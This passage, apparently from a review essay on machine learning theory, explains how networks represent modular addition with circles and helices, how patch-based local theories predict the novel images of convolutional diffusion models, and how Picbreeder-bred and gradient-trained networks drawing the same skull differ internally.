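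The clock and the pizza can be considered one algorithm or two, depending partly on how closely they are compared, because the two networks' scores still depend differently on the distance between the inputs. More seriously, many accurate networks have no circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* reports that only 34% of the one-layer transformers that got every unseen sum right had circular embeddings by its strict measure. Others had lines or three-dimensional curves, which the paper leaves largely unexplained. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a "robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition, which seems too strong given the 34% figure.

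### Addition in language models

Some large language models use circles to add, though they are not trained specifically on modular arithmetic. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums right, respectively. Their vectors for the numbers roughly fit a combination of a straight line and four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, like a coiled spring, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a generalised helix.

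The circle of 100 gives both digits of a two-digit answer, while the circle of 10 gives only the last digit but tolerates larger errors. For 47 + 36, the angles on the circle of 100 are 169.2 and 129.6 degrees, which add up to 298.8, the position of 83. Neighbouring answers there are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 83 into 84. On the circle of 10, the angles are 252 and 216 degrees, which add up to 468, or 108 after subtracting a full turn. That is the position of 3, the correct last digit, and its neighbours are 36 degrees away.

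Text statistics can also produce circles, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence that the models use them. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation vector. Substituting the model's own vector for the right number raised the right answer's score by 8.34. A vector built from the helix formula raised it by 7.21, and one built from the same number of principal components raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. The helix did worse than the principal components on three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so it probably isn't the models' whole representation of numbers.

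In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two helices together, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the answer, and later layers convert it into a word. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, but the name is premature because they could not find the step that combines the two angles, which is where the clock and pizza algorithms differ. They also cite a competing account by Nikankin and colleagues, in which models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb instead of one algorithm.

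*Arithmetic in the Wild* identifies 28 neurons that perform addition in one layer of Llama, about 0.2% of that layer's total. Each group of these neurons adds on a circle of a different period. The same neurons handle ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours. When the researchers copied part of the activation vector from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February", which is month 14 counting from January. They also copied vectors into ordinary sums from month questions that Llama had got wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October. In 63% of these tests, Llama then produced the correct sum, in this case 30, which shows that it had added correctly but failed to turn the result into a month.

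Circles may appear only when the task favors them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that the outcome depended on how the text was split into tokens. If an answer spans several tokens, the model has to compute each one as a sum modulo 1000, and circles develop. If the whole answer is one token, other methods work too, and whether circles appear depends on the training algorithm. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a model of addition in which noise disturbs the carried digit, so answers to ten-digit sums are often off by one.

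### A closed set of answers

By the four tests, the account of how networks learn modular addition is one of the best explanations of generalisation available. Parallelograms predict how many unseen sums a simple network will get right, and the pizza formula predicts which sums will be hardest. Removing the five frequencies ruins the answers, while removing the rest improves them. The account also passes the contrast test unusually well, because it explains what changes inside a single network as it moves from memorising to calculating.

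Even for these small networks, Nanda and colleagues cannot predict when grokking will happen, and their method of tracking progress towards it uses frequencies they knew only after training had finished. Their account held for other primes and for networks with more layers, but it does not cover the accurate networks without circles.

The novelty is also very modest. The network correctly answers sums it has not seen, but each answer comes from a fixed set of 113 symbols, and people learn nothing new from the answers.

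Several features of the task made such a complete analysis possible. The researchers already knew what the network was supposed to compute and that angles are a natural way to compute it, so they knew to look for sines and cosines. They could run the network on every possible input. The task also has an exact symmetry, since adding 1 to the first number and subtracting 1 from the second never changes the answer. This symmetry allows a few waves to describe the whole calculation. Even so, Nanda's team needed a great deal of manual work to analyze a network with one layer. Writing short stories on request is a task with no correct answers to check against, no complete list of inputs, and no exact symmetry that determines which changes to a request should leave the story the same.

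## A theory that predicts the new images of diffusion models

For one class of image generator, researchers can predict fairly accurately which new picture a trained network will draw. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, derived their predictions from the training images and two limits on how the network processes a picture, without needing to interpret its activation vectors.

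### From noise to a picture

These generators are diffusion models. To train one, a program takes a training image y (a list of pixel values) and mixes it with random noise:

x = √a · y + √(1 − a) · noise

The number a runs from 1, which leaves the image clean, to 0, which leaves only noise. The network receives x and a, and training adjusts its weights to minimize the average squared error of its estimate of y.

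To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and raises a from 0 to 1 in small steps. At each step, the network estimates the clean image and the program moves x slightly towards that estimate. In the version that Kamb and Ganguli studied, the program adds no more noise after the start, so the starting noise determines the final image.

Papers usually describe these steps in terms of the score function. If p(x) is the probability density of noisy images at a given noise level, the score s(x) points in the direction in which log p(x) rises fastest. A standard result connects it to the best possible estimate of the clean image, D(x):

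s(x) = (√a · D(x) − x) / (1 − a)

A network that learns to remove noise is therefore also learning the score.

### Why perfect training would produce copies

For a finite training set, there is an exact formula for the best estimate. The squared error is smallest when the estimate is an average of the training images, each weighted by the probability that it was the source of x. The noise follows a bell curve, so this probability falls quickly with distance:

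D(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ

wᵢ = exp(−‖x − √a yᵢ‖² / 2(1 − a)) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − √a yⱼ‖² / 2(1 − a))

The weights have the same form as the neighbour probabilities in t-SNE. Putting D(x) into the equation for the score gives

s(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ (√a yᵢ − x) / (1 − a)

so x moves towards a mixture of the training images, with the most weight on the nearest one.

Suppose images have only one pixel and the training set consists of a black image (−1) and a white one (1). Divide x by √a to undo the shrinking, and let σ² be the variance of the remaining noise. If the result is 0.2, the ratio of the white image's weight to the black one's is exp(0.4/σ²). When σ² is 1, this ratio is about 1.5, so white has about 60% of the weight and black 40%. When σ² falls to 0.04, the ratio is about 22,000. Any move towards white also increases white's weight, which strengthens the next move. Full-sized images behave the same way,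 and by the end a single training image has practically all the weight. A perfectly trained model would therefore generate only its training images.

Kamb and Ganguli conclude that any originality must come from a failure to reach the optimum of training. In modular addition, by contrast, a network can get both the training sums and the unseen sums all right. Marion and Wu (2026) stress this difference in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*. They also separate novelty (the outputs are not copies) from fidelity (the outputs resemble real images), which people often lump together as generalisation. This leaves the question of why diffusion models miss the optimum in a way that produces sensible pictures.

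### Two limits on the network

Kamb and Ganguli looked for the answer in convolutional networks, a common design for processing images. Each layer computes each pixel's new values from a small window around it, using the same weights at every position. The part of the image that can affect a pixel grows with each added layer, but it may still be less than the whole image. An eight-layer ResNet in the study could use at most a 17 × 17 window of a 32 × 32 image for each pixel.

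The limited window is called locality. Using the same weights everywhere gives translation equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible estimate for a network with either limit or both.

Equivariance alone changes very little. The network has to treat a picture and a shifted copy of it alike, so the best estimate comes from applying the earlier formula to a training set that also includes every shifted copy of every training image. Such a model could generate only the training images and shifted copies of them.

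Locality has a much larger effect. Let P be the noisy patch around one pixel, and let d(P) be the estimate of that pixel's clean value c. A local network has to give the same estimate whenever it receives the same patch. Among all the cases with that patch, the average of (d − c)² is smallest where its derivative is zero:

average of 2(d − c) = 0, so d = average of c

The best estimate is thus the average clean value among those cases. To compute it, we need the probability that each training image was the source, given the patch alone. If Pᵢ is the patch at the same place in training image i, and cᵢ is its centre pixel, then

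d(P) = Σᵢ wᵢ(P) cᵢ, with wᵢ(P) proportional to exp(−‖P − √a Pᵢ‖² / 2(1 − a))

This formula looks almost the same as the one for whole images, except that each pixel has its own weights. So the top left of a picture can move towards one training photograph while the bottom right moves towards another.

With both limits, the sum runs over every patch at every position in every training image, so a piece of sky from the top of one photograph could end up at the bottom of a new one. Kamb and Ganguli call this formula the equivariant local score machine. It generates images without any training, since it only compares patches.

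The formula needs a correction near the edges of an image because most convolutional networks pad images with zeros, which lets them detect how close a pixel is to the edge. The corrected formula compares a patch near an edge only with training patches at the same distance from that edge, and a patch in a corner only with training patches from the same position in that corner.

### Patch mosaics

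According to a theorem, if the process settles down, every pixel of the finished picture has exactly the colour of the centre pixel of the training patch closest to the finished patch around it. This is because the factor 1/(1 − a) in the score grows without limit as the noise disappears, so a pixel can settle only if the difference between its value and its estimate shrinks to zero. Meanwhile, the weights concentrate on the nearest patch, so the estimate becomes that patch's centre pixel. Kamb and Ganguli call such a picture a "locally consistent patch mosaic".

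Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, with 3 × 3 windows and edges that wrap round. The only training patches are all black or all white, and a window is closer to the one that matches at least five of its nine pixels. A picture is therefore allowed if every pixel has the majority colour of the window around it.

Vertical stripes satisfy this condition if they are at least two pixels wide, because at least two of the three columns in the window around any pixel then match that pixel's colour, giving at least six matching pixels out of nine. In a stripe one pixel wide, only three of the nine match, so the pattern fails. Counting the two training images, 46 patterns of vertical stripes pass on a grid 8 pixels wide, and 2,206 pass on a grid 16 pixels wide. Horizontal stripes and many irregular shapes also pass, whereas a perfectly trained model would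 draw only two pictures.

All but two of these patterns are novel, but whether they are good depends on where the training images came from. If the source only produces blank black or white pages, every striped pattern is a mistake. Mixing patches makes more sense for photographs, where the sky in one corner places few restrictions on the grass in another.

### Predictions for individual pictures

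To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained the ResNet and a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again. The training images were handwritten digits, items of clothing, small colour photographs and faces. The formula needs a patch size for each noise level, so they tried a range of sizes and kept those that best matched the trained network. The best size shrank from a large part of the picture at the start to 3 × 3 pixels at the end.

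They then gave the formula and the network the same starting noise, 100 times for each combination, and compared the finished pictures. The table gives the median r², which measures how well the pixel values of one picture predict those of the other, where 1 is a perfect match. The "copying" column gives the median r² for the formula that only reproduces training images.

| Network | Images | Best local theory | Copying |
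|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Digits | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| ResNet | Clothing | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| ResNet | Photographs | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| ResNet | Faces | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| U-Net | Digits | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| U-Net | Clothing | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| U-Net | Photographs | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| U-Net | Faces | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| U-Net with attention | Photographs | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The photographs are the most impressive case. On clothing, even copying scores 0.80 for the U-Net, probably because most shirts look alike. The measure also depends mostly on large light and dark areas, so a score can be high despite errors in fine detail. The networks in the table took 150 steps to generate each image, while the formula took 20. When the networks also took 20, the convolutional ones matched the formula a little less well, with medians from 0.81 to 0.94, and Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for this.

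The formula with both limits is the best fit for seven of the eight convolutional combinations. The exception is the U-Net trained on faces, for which the formula with locality alone fits best. This U-Net's window can cover the whole picture, so it can detect each pixel's position, which is useful because the eyes and mouths in the training images are always in about the same places.

Kamb and Ganguli also tested the formula against a ResNet whose edges wrap around, trained on digits. Both the network and the formula produced patterns that looked more like textures than separate digits. The match was weaker here, at 0.77, but copying scored only 0.15.

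The theory also predicts the networks' mistakes. The trained networks sometimes drew trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula produced the same errors from the same noise. Late in the process, each pixel depends on a window less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can turn into a leg regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere. People often notice wrong numbers of fingers and limbs in AI-generated images, and this explains them much more precisely than saying that the network doesn't understand bodies.

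Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues independently reached a similar patch-based account in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024). Over much of the noise range, averages over patches matched their networks' estimates better than the formula for perfect training did. According to Kamb and Ganguli, Niedoba and colleagues' predictions were less accurate because they did not study purely convolutional networks, where locality is strongest.

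### Does locality come from the network or the data?

Kamb and Ganguli had to measure the patch sizes because their theory doesn't predict them. The U-Net's local behavior is also surprising, since its window can cover the whole picture. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that locality comes from correlations between pixels in the training images, not from the convolutional design.

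They start from the best estimate that a purely linear formula can make, known as the Wiener filter. It splits a noisy image into the principal components of the training set and multiplies each one by

variance / (variance + σ²)

where the variance is that of the component and σ² is that of the noise. Components that vary a lot pass through almost unchanged, while those weaker than the noise nearly disappear.

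Two pixels are enough to show how this produces locality. Suppose that each has variance 1 and that their correlation is 0.9. One principal component follows what the pixels have in common and has variance 1.9, and the other follows their difference and has variance 0.1. If the noise variance is 1, the filter multiplies these components by 0.66 and 0.09. Converting back to pixels gives

estimate of pixel 1 = 0.37 × pixel 1 + 0.28 × pixel 2

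so the neighbour counts for almost as much as the pixel itself. If the noise variance is 0.01, the two numbers become 0.95 and 0.04, and the neighbour hardly matters. If the pixels were uncorrelated, the second number would be zero at any noise level. The filter therefore uses other pixels only if they are correlated with the one it is estimating, and uses them less as the noise falls. This would explain why the patches shrink.

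Trained networks followed the same pattern. On a varied set of small photographs, each output pixel depended mainly on its surroundings. On a set of centred faces, output pixels also depended on distant parts of the image, and pixels around one eye affected the other eye. The team then added correlations between distant pixels to the training images, using changes too slight for a person to notice, and the networks came to depend on those distant pixels. This is strong evidence that the data can determine where a network gets its information. Replacing the square patches in Kamb and Ganguli's formula with windows computed from the data also improved its predictions, without requiring measurements of a trained network.

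More surprisingly, the linear filter on its own matched the trained networks better than the earlier theories did. This should lower confidence in the benchmark as well as in the theories. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (Levine and Weiss, 2026) proves that a diffusion model with a linear denoiser can only sample from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the training set, so it can't reproduce any structure beyond averages and correlations between pairs of pixels. If such a filter beats the earlier theories, the benchmark score probably depends much more on the broad layout of a picture than on its details.

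To test the opposite claim, that the network's design matters, Levine and Weiss also trained several U-Nets on the same 1,000 faces and started them from the same noise. The standard version has three pooling steps, which shrink the image so that later layers cover a wider area. It produced fairly realistic faces that were not in the training set. With four pooling steps, the network mostly copied training images, and with two, it produced badly distorted faces. Using fewer channels (the separate values that a layer computes at each position) made the faces blurry. When the network treated opposite edges of the image as adjacent, it placed features without regard to where they belong.

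The training set had the same statistics every time, so statistics alone can't explain the differences. Window size can't either, because it was the same in the standard network, the one with fewer channels and the one with wrapped edges. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only if the biases of its design suit the images it has to generate.

These findings are easier to reconcile than the papers suggest. The network relies on different pixels when the data change, and its design determines whether it copies, distorts or draws something new. According to a revised summary of the work by Lukoianov and colleagues, architecture affects the quality of the pictures, but its main role is to capture patterns already in the data. The result with the 1,000 faces is evidence against that, since one extra pooling step made the difference between new faces and copies.

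### Training that stops before copying begins

Marion and Wu instead think that practical models don't copy their training images largely because training ends too early. Earlier studies had found that the number of training steps before a model starts to copy grows in proportion to the size of its training set, so with a large enough dataset, training ends long before that point. Marion and Wu think the open question is what models learn before then. Their experiments also showed that standard measures of image quality can miss copying. These measures compare a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones, and the results were nearly the same whether the real pictures were training images or unseen images, even while a model was changing from producing new pictures to producing copies.

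Stopping training early explains why there are no copies, but not which pictures appear instead. The local theory may help explain that. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) compared the theory with U-Nets that use attention and with diffusion transformers, neither of which has to work locally. Early in training, the theory predicted individual pictures with median r² values of about 0.85 to 0.93. The match peaked after roughly 10 to 30 passes through the training data and then slowly declined. These more flexible networks seem to start with something like the local solution and then move away from it.

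The same team worked out when a local model starts to copy. Picking out one image from 50,000 takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits of information. If a noisy patch carries less information than that about its source, many training images remain plausible and the model blends them. If it carries more, one image dominates and the model copies the pixel from it. Larger patches, less noise and smaller training sets all make copying more likely. This is another reason for the patches to shrink as the noise falls, because a patch that leaves its source ambiguous in heavy noise would identify it in light noise.

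In another experiment, Hunt and colleagues split a training set into two halves with no images in common. They trained a U-Net and a transformer on each half and also applied the local formula to each. From the same starting noise, all six produced very similar pictures. The pictures must therefore depend mostly on patterns common enough to occur in both halves, and not much on scraps of particular photographs, so the word "mosaic" is slightly misleading.

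### Attention and whole objects

The last row of the table shows the hardest test for the original theory, because attention lets every part of a picture affect every other part. Kamb and Ganguli used a U-Net with attention that others had trained, and kept the patch sizes they had measured on the ResNet. The median r² fell to 0.77, but the theory still beat copying on 95% of the pictures.

Most commonly, the formula produced a muddled mosaic and the network drew a recognisable object with nearly the same colours and layout. The network had often separated a figure from the background and smoothed out the rest. Some of its other pictures were as muddled as the theory predicted, and some were coherent but looked little like the prediction. Attention seems to supply much of the coherence that local patches can't, but the theory doesn't explain how.

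### More objects than in training

Most people use image generators by typing a description, and the original theory doesn't cover that. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, extended it to requests with several parts. Suppose that a request c₁ controls one region A of the picture, a request c₂ controls a separate region B, and the two regions are independent. Ignoring the background, the probability of a picture is then a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

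log p(x | c₁, c₂) = log p(x_A | c₁) + log p(x_B | c₂)

The score at a pixel in region A is the slope of this sum as that pixel changes. The last term doesn't contain the pixel, so the score there depends only on region A and request c₁. The theory of word analogies also used a log to turn a product into a sum. Bradley also proved the converse, that if a score has this pattern, the regions are independent. A model that has learned such a score from pictures of three objects should be able to draw seven, because adding objects doesn't change the score within each region.

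Bradley tested this on computer-generated scenes of simple objects. The models trained on scenes with one to three objects and were then asked for more, so any correct picture with four or more was novel. One model, whose requests marked every object's location on a grid, correctly drew up to seven objects. A second, whose requests listed the same locations as coordinates, reached only three, and a third, whose training requests marked just one of the objects, reached two. These limits are generous because a model only had to succeed some of the time. Only the model that reached seven had scores that depended mainly on nearby pixels and nearby parts of the request.

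Bradley then rebuilt the model that had managed only two objects so that its scores had to be local. With the same training data and the same kind of request, it managed nine. This is good evidence that locality was the cause, because the change of design gave the model an ability that it otherwise didn't learn. In Park and colleagues' experiment with coloured circles, by contrast, edits brought out a combination that the model could already draw.

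This is harder to apply to a description such as "a watercolour of a cat", because the style affects every pixel. The parts of the description might still be independent inside the network, so Bradley measured how naming each of 24 concepts, such as animals, foods and styles of art, shifted the activation vectors of SDXL, a large text-to-image model. The theory requires the shifts for independent concepts to have a cosine similarity of zero. The average was 0.27 to 0.33 for concepts from different categories and 0.41 to 0.47 for concepts from the same category.

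Bradley treats this as evidence of the predicted structure, but it looks weak. The cosines between categories are well above zero, and even zero would not have proved independence. The ratio of similarity within categories to similarity between them is 1.4 to 1.6 inside the network, compared with 1.42 for pixels. The network's internal space therefore separates these concepts only slightly better than the pixels do, if at all.

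Nobody outside the company that made SDXL knows exactly what was in its training data, so Bradley repeated the analysis on a smaller model with a known training set. The results were similar, and the model could draw a cow jumping over a candlestick, a combination that was not in its training images.

### From pixels to tokens

Some diffusion models work with symbols from a fixed list, such as word tokens or a small set of colours, instead of continuous values. Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, derived the local theory for a version in which noise replaces some tokens with random ones. Distance is now the number of tokens at which two patches differ. If each token has a probability α of escaping the noise and there are K possible tokens, every extra mismatch divides a training patch's weight by

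1 + αK / (1 − α)

With two colours and α = 0.5, this is 3, so a training patch that differs from the noisy patch in four places has one ninth the weight of one that differs in two.

On two-colour digits with 5 × 5 windows, the formula and a trained network agreed on the most likely colour 99% of the time. On photographs reduced to eight colours, they agreed 92% of the time with 3 × 3 windows and 82% with 7 × 7. Larger windows and more colours allow far more possible patches, so fewer have a close match among the 5,000 training images. These tests compared estimates for single pixels, which is easier than predicting whole pictures.

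The theory has to be modified for masked diffusion, a version that diffusion language models use. Here the noise hides tokens instead of changing them, so every visible token is correct. The formula then counts only training patches that match all the visible tokens exactly. If there are none, it gives no prediction, although trained networks still produce an output. Bechara and colleagues therefore count near matches too, and a number fitted to each network sets how much they count. This brought the theory closer to the networks in eight of the nine settings they list. On photographs with eight colours and 5 × 5 windows, the error (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) fell from 4.20 to 0.11. But the fitted number describes how a network handles unfamiliar patches without explaining it, and much of the novelty in masked diffusion has to come from how the network handles them.

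### Distances between patches, not activation vectors

For convolutional networks, this theory is probably the best explanation of novel outputs so far. It predicts individual pictures, including their faults. It explains why the pictures aren't copies of training images and why small areas of them look sensible, and its predictions change correctly when researchers change how the network handles the edges of the image. Kamb and Ganguli measured only how large an area of the picture the network uses to estimate each pixel and derived the rest from constraints, whereas Nanda's team had to study a network's internal workings to analyse modular addition.

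The theory is still geometric, since everything in it depends on distances, but these are distances between patches of pixels, which anyone could compute without a network. The predicted images would be the same whether the activation vectors formed circles, clusters or nothing recognisable, as long as the network came close to the best local estimate. *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory* (Neogi and Iqbal, 2026) uses even less detail, describing how distant pixels become related early in the process with an equation that has only a few parameters. Explaining this kind of novelty therefore does not require the geometry of learned representations.

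*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues, 2023) found that trained denoising networks, like the linear filter, keep some components of an image and shrink others. The filter uses the same components for every image, but a trained network's components adapt to the contours and smooth areas of each image. This helps explain fidelity, because it describes how a network can remove noise without blurring an edge that was not in its training images. But these components are patterns in images, found by measuring how the output pixels respond to changes in the input pixels, so they too describe what the network computes and not how its hidden layers are arranged.

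Hidden layers may matter more where the local theory fails, which is mainly in producing whole objects. Levine and Weiss mention research by Kadkhodaie and others that links realistic images to sparse features related to their content. Researchers could test whether such features turn a muddled mosaic into a recognisable horse. They could choose starting noise for which the theory predicts a mosaic but the full network produces a horse, then remove the features while the network is running. If the picture became the predicted mosaic, and removing equally large random features left the horse intact, the representation space would explain something that distances between patches cannot.

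## Networks with the same output and different internal structure

The patch theory predicts pictures without using a network's hidden layers, but those layers may still matter for what the network could do after a small change. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies this with pairs of small networks that draw the same picture. People bred one network of each pair on a website called Picbreeder, and the researchers trained the other in the usual way. The best-known pair draws a skull, and the two networks' hidden layers look completely different.

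### A picture of everything a network does

Each of these networks draws a single picture, one pixel at a time. Its input is a pixel's position and its output is a colour:

(hue, saturation, brightness) = f(x, y, d, 1), where d = 1.4 √(x² + y²)

The coordinates x and y run from −1 to 1, and d depends on the distance from the centre. A program draws the picture by running the network once for every pixel, so the picture shows the network's output for every input on the grid. Nobody could display a language model's output for every possible input.

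Researchers can look at the hidden layers in the same way, by colouring each pixel according to one neuron's activation there. Each pixel has an activation vector in every layer, and the image shows one coordinate of the vectors in that neuron's layer.

The neurons use several different functions. A sine produces repeating patterns, for example, and a bell curve produces symmetry:

G(s) = 2e^(−s²) − 1

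A neuron that computes G(x) has the value 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so the left and right halves of its image mirror each other. If a later neuron's only inputs are G(x), y and d, its image must also be symmetric.

Visitors to Picbreeder saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked as parents. An algorithm called NEAT then produced the next generation by randomly changing the parents' weights and sometimes adding neurons or connections, so networks that started small grew over time. Visitors could publish their pictures for others to breed further. Most networks of this type draw shapeless blobs, but visitors found thousands of interesting pictures. Kenneth Stanley, who worked on both Picbreeder and the new study, said in an interview quoted by Budd and Scarfe that the people who bred the skull "were not thinking about skulls".

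Kumar and colleagues rewrote the bred network in standard layers without changing what it computes. They then trained the same layers from new random weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. After 100,000 steps on all 65,536 pixels, the trained network's skull looked identical to the original. All three attempts at training with the bred network's original, much sparser wiring had failed.

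### Order and patchwork

In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. The network has only 24 distinct internal patterns, and its other neurons only pass these patterns on to later layers. Different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's internal patterns are irregular and many are finely detailed, and the two sides of the skull don't match until the output layer.

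The researchers then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the bred network, one weight changed how wide the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In a bred network that draws an apple, one weight swung the stem from side to side. Varying weights in the trained networks mostly produced meaningless distortions. Some weights in the trained apple network changed the apple's size, but they also changed the stem.

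A made-up example shows how networks that agree on every pixel can react so differently to a weight change. One network computes x² directly, and another adds (x² + x) and −x, which also gives x². If one weight in the direct network is reduced by a fifth, the output becomes 0.8x², which is still symmetric, with a value of 0.2 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. If the same reduction affects the −x part of the other network, the x terms no longer cancel exactly, and the output becomes x² + 0.2x, which is 0.35 at x = 0.5 and 0.15 at x = −0.5.

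Trained networks seem to rely on this kind of cancellation. The team trained networks with a more common design, in which neurons only replace negative numbers with zero. The neurons' images contained skull shapes covered in erratic fine patterns, which cancelled out by the final output.

### Fractured and entangled

Kumar and colleagues call the bred network's structure a unified factored representation. It is unified because the network represents each concept once and reuses it, and factored because the network keeps independent things separate. The opposite is a fractured entangled representation, in which a network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms and mixes up things that should be independent. For example, an image generator would be entangled if changing a person's hair colour also changed the leaves in the background. According to the fractured entangled representation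 hypothesis, networks trained towards a fixed objective, typically by gradient descent, tend to develop this kind of representation.

The argument about generalisation is that a network can handle topics with little training data well if it applies principles it has learned elsewhere. If it has learned a separate version of a principle for each familiar context, it may have no version that applies in a new one. The team expects this problem to be worst at the frontier of knowledge, where there is little text to learn from.

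According to the argument about creativity, inventing a new example of something requires understanding its regularities. Someone who breaks one rule usually keeps the others. A designer who draws a butterfly with one small wing may still squeeze the large wing's pattern into it, so the result looks like a possible butterfly. Budd and Scarfe accept this argument. Their example of shallow understanding is a forger who can copy the Mona Lisa perfectly but can't paint a new portrait. They add that creative work requires understanding how the ideas it borrows developed.

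The bred skull network fits Boden's idea of a conceptual space rather well, because small changes to its weights usually produce another skull. But its orderly structure can't explain why it draws the original skull, since the patchwork network draws it too. The structure can only help explain what happens when something changes. In causal terms, two representations can be equivalent on everything observed and still differ under intervention (*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, 2025).

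### How much the skull proves

The researchers chose weight changes for the paper that show each network favorably but are also typical of most of its weights, and they published all the others online. A 2018 study by Huizinga, Stanley and Clune had also found that this kind of order was common in Picbreeder networks. Still, the comparison depends on what looks meaningful to the researchers, and it would be more convincing if people rated randomly chosen changes without knowing which network they came from.

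The count of 24 patterns is also less impressive than it seems, because many neurons in the rewritten network only copy a value from one layer to the next. Training from random weights doesn't favor preserving those copies, so a network trained that way will probably have many more distinct patterns, even if some of them are useful.

PCA gave little sign that the trained network is orderly in different coordinates. Its principal components looked slightly more organised than its neurons but nowhere near as organised as the bred network. Changing groups of weights in random directions, which doesn't favour any particular rotation of the space, still produced meaningful variations in the bred network and distortions in the trained one.

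This makes a hidden rotation unlikely, but if only a few directions were meaningful, a random one would probably miss them. This is why researchers who steer language models calculate a direction from examples. A harder test would be to train both networks to draw the skull with its mouth open and compare how many training steps each needs.

The two networks also have different histories. In the bred skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, well before anything looked like a skull, and later generations inherited it. Kumar and colleagues think this order of discovery matters most. But the bred network also had fewer connections, started small and grew, and was selected by people who may simply like symmetric shapes.

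Some studies help to separate these causes. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks toward specific Picbreeder images, with no people choosing parents. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the ones people had bred, which suggests that having a fixed target matters, although a larger network isn't necessarily a fractured one. Earle, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, replaced Picbreeder's visitors with AI models that process both images and text, which also bred novel pictures. Examining these networks could show whether human taste is necessary for the orderly structure.

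A network's depth and wiring also seem to affect its internal structure. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that gradient descent can produce networks that build their output from reusable parts, but only at certain depths and with certain sparse connections. Which connections remained mattered more than sparsity alone, and networks that were too shallow or too deep became fractured. If this is right, gradient descent can find orderly solutions without Picbreeder's long, indirect search, but most networks don't have the right design.

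The biggest gap is that the experiment doesn't test generalisation, since each network produces one picture and the trained network's training data included every pixel of it. The new skulls also came from changing weights, whereas a language model normally produces new outputs from new inputs while its weights stay fixed. In the team's analogy, the whole picture corresponds to all the answers a language model could give, so a winking skull corresponds to a slightly different model rather than a new answer from the same model. This makes the experiment more relevant to further learning than to the new outputs of a finished network.

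Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network to draw two, four, eight or more skulls, with an extra input that selects which one. This would come much closer to testing novelty, especially if researchers withheld some combinations from training, such as a winking skull with an open mouth. It might also show whether more examples lead a network to use a single representation of symmetry for all the skulls.

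### From skulls to language models

The team's case that large models are fractured rests on an analogy and on examples of inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as nine things in all three attempts. Asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered ten each time. GPT-4 got both right. The team says GPT-4 may have developed a single method of counting, or may have separate methods that cover more cases.

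That caution is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test from answers alone, because a wrong answer counts as evidence of fracture but a right answer doesn't rule it out.

Their newer examples have other possible explanations. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but failed to replace chosen words in a sentence. Replacing words often makes a sentence ungrammatical, and a model trained on ordinary text will tend to avoid that, so the two tasks aren't equally difficult. An image generator from the same period could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. This is a better example because the model could evidently draw an extra thumb. However, its training data may have included too few pictures of apes' hands. Each comparison used only three attempts per request.

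Evidence on whether networks learn general mechanisms is mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which a network trained on the board game Othello learned many narrow rules for particular squares instead of general rules for the whole board. But Llama 3.1 8B shares neurons between ordinary sums and calendar questions, and these neurons look like a unified mechanism for addition.

There is also a theoretical reason for networks to represent independent factors separately. Suppose a text depends on three independent factors, each with ten possible states. Tracking the probability of every combination takes 1,000 numbers. Tracking each factor separately takes only 27, nine per factor, because the tenth probability follows from the other nine. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that transformers use the 27-number form, with a separate set of perpendicular directions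 for each factor.

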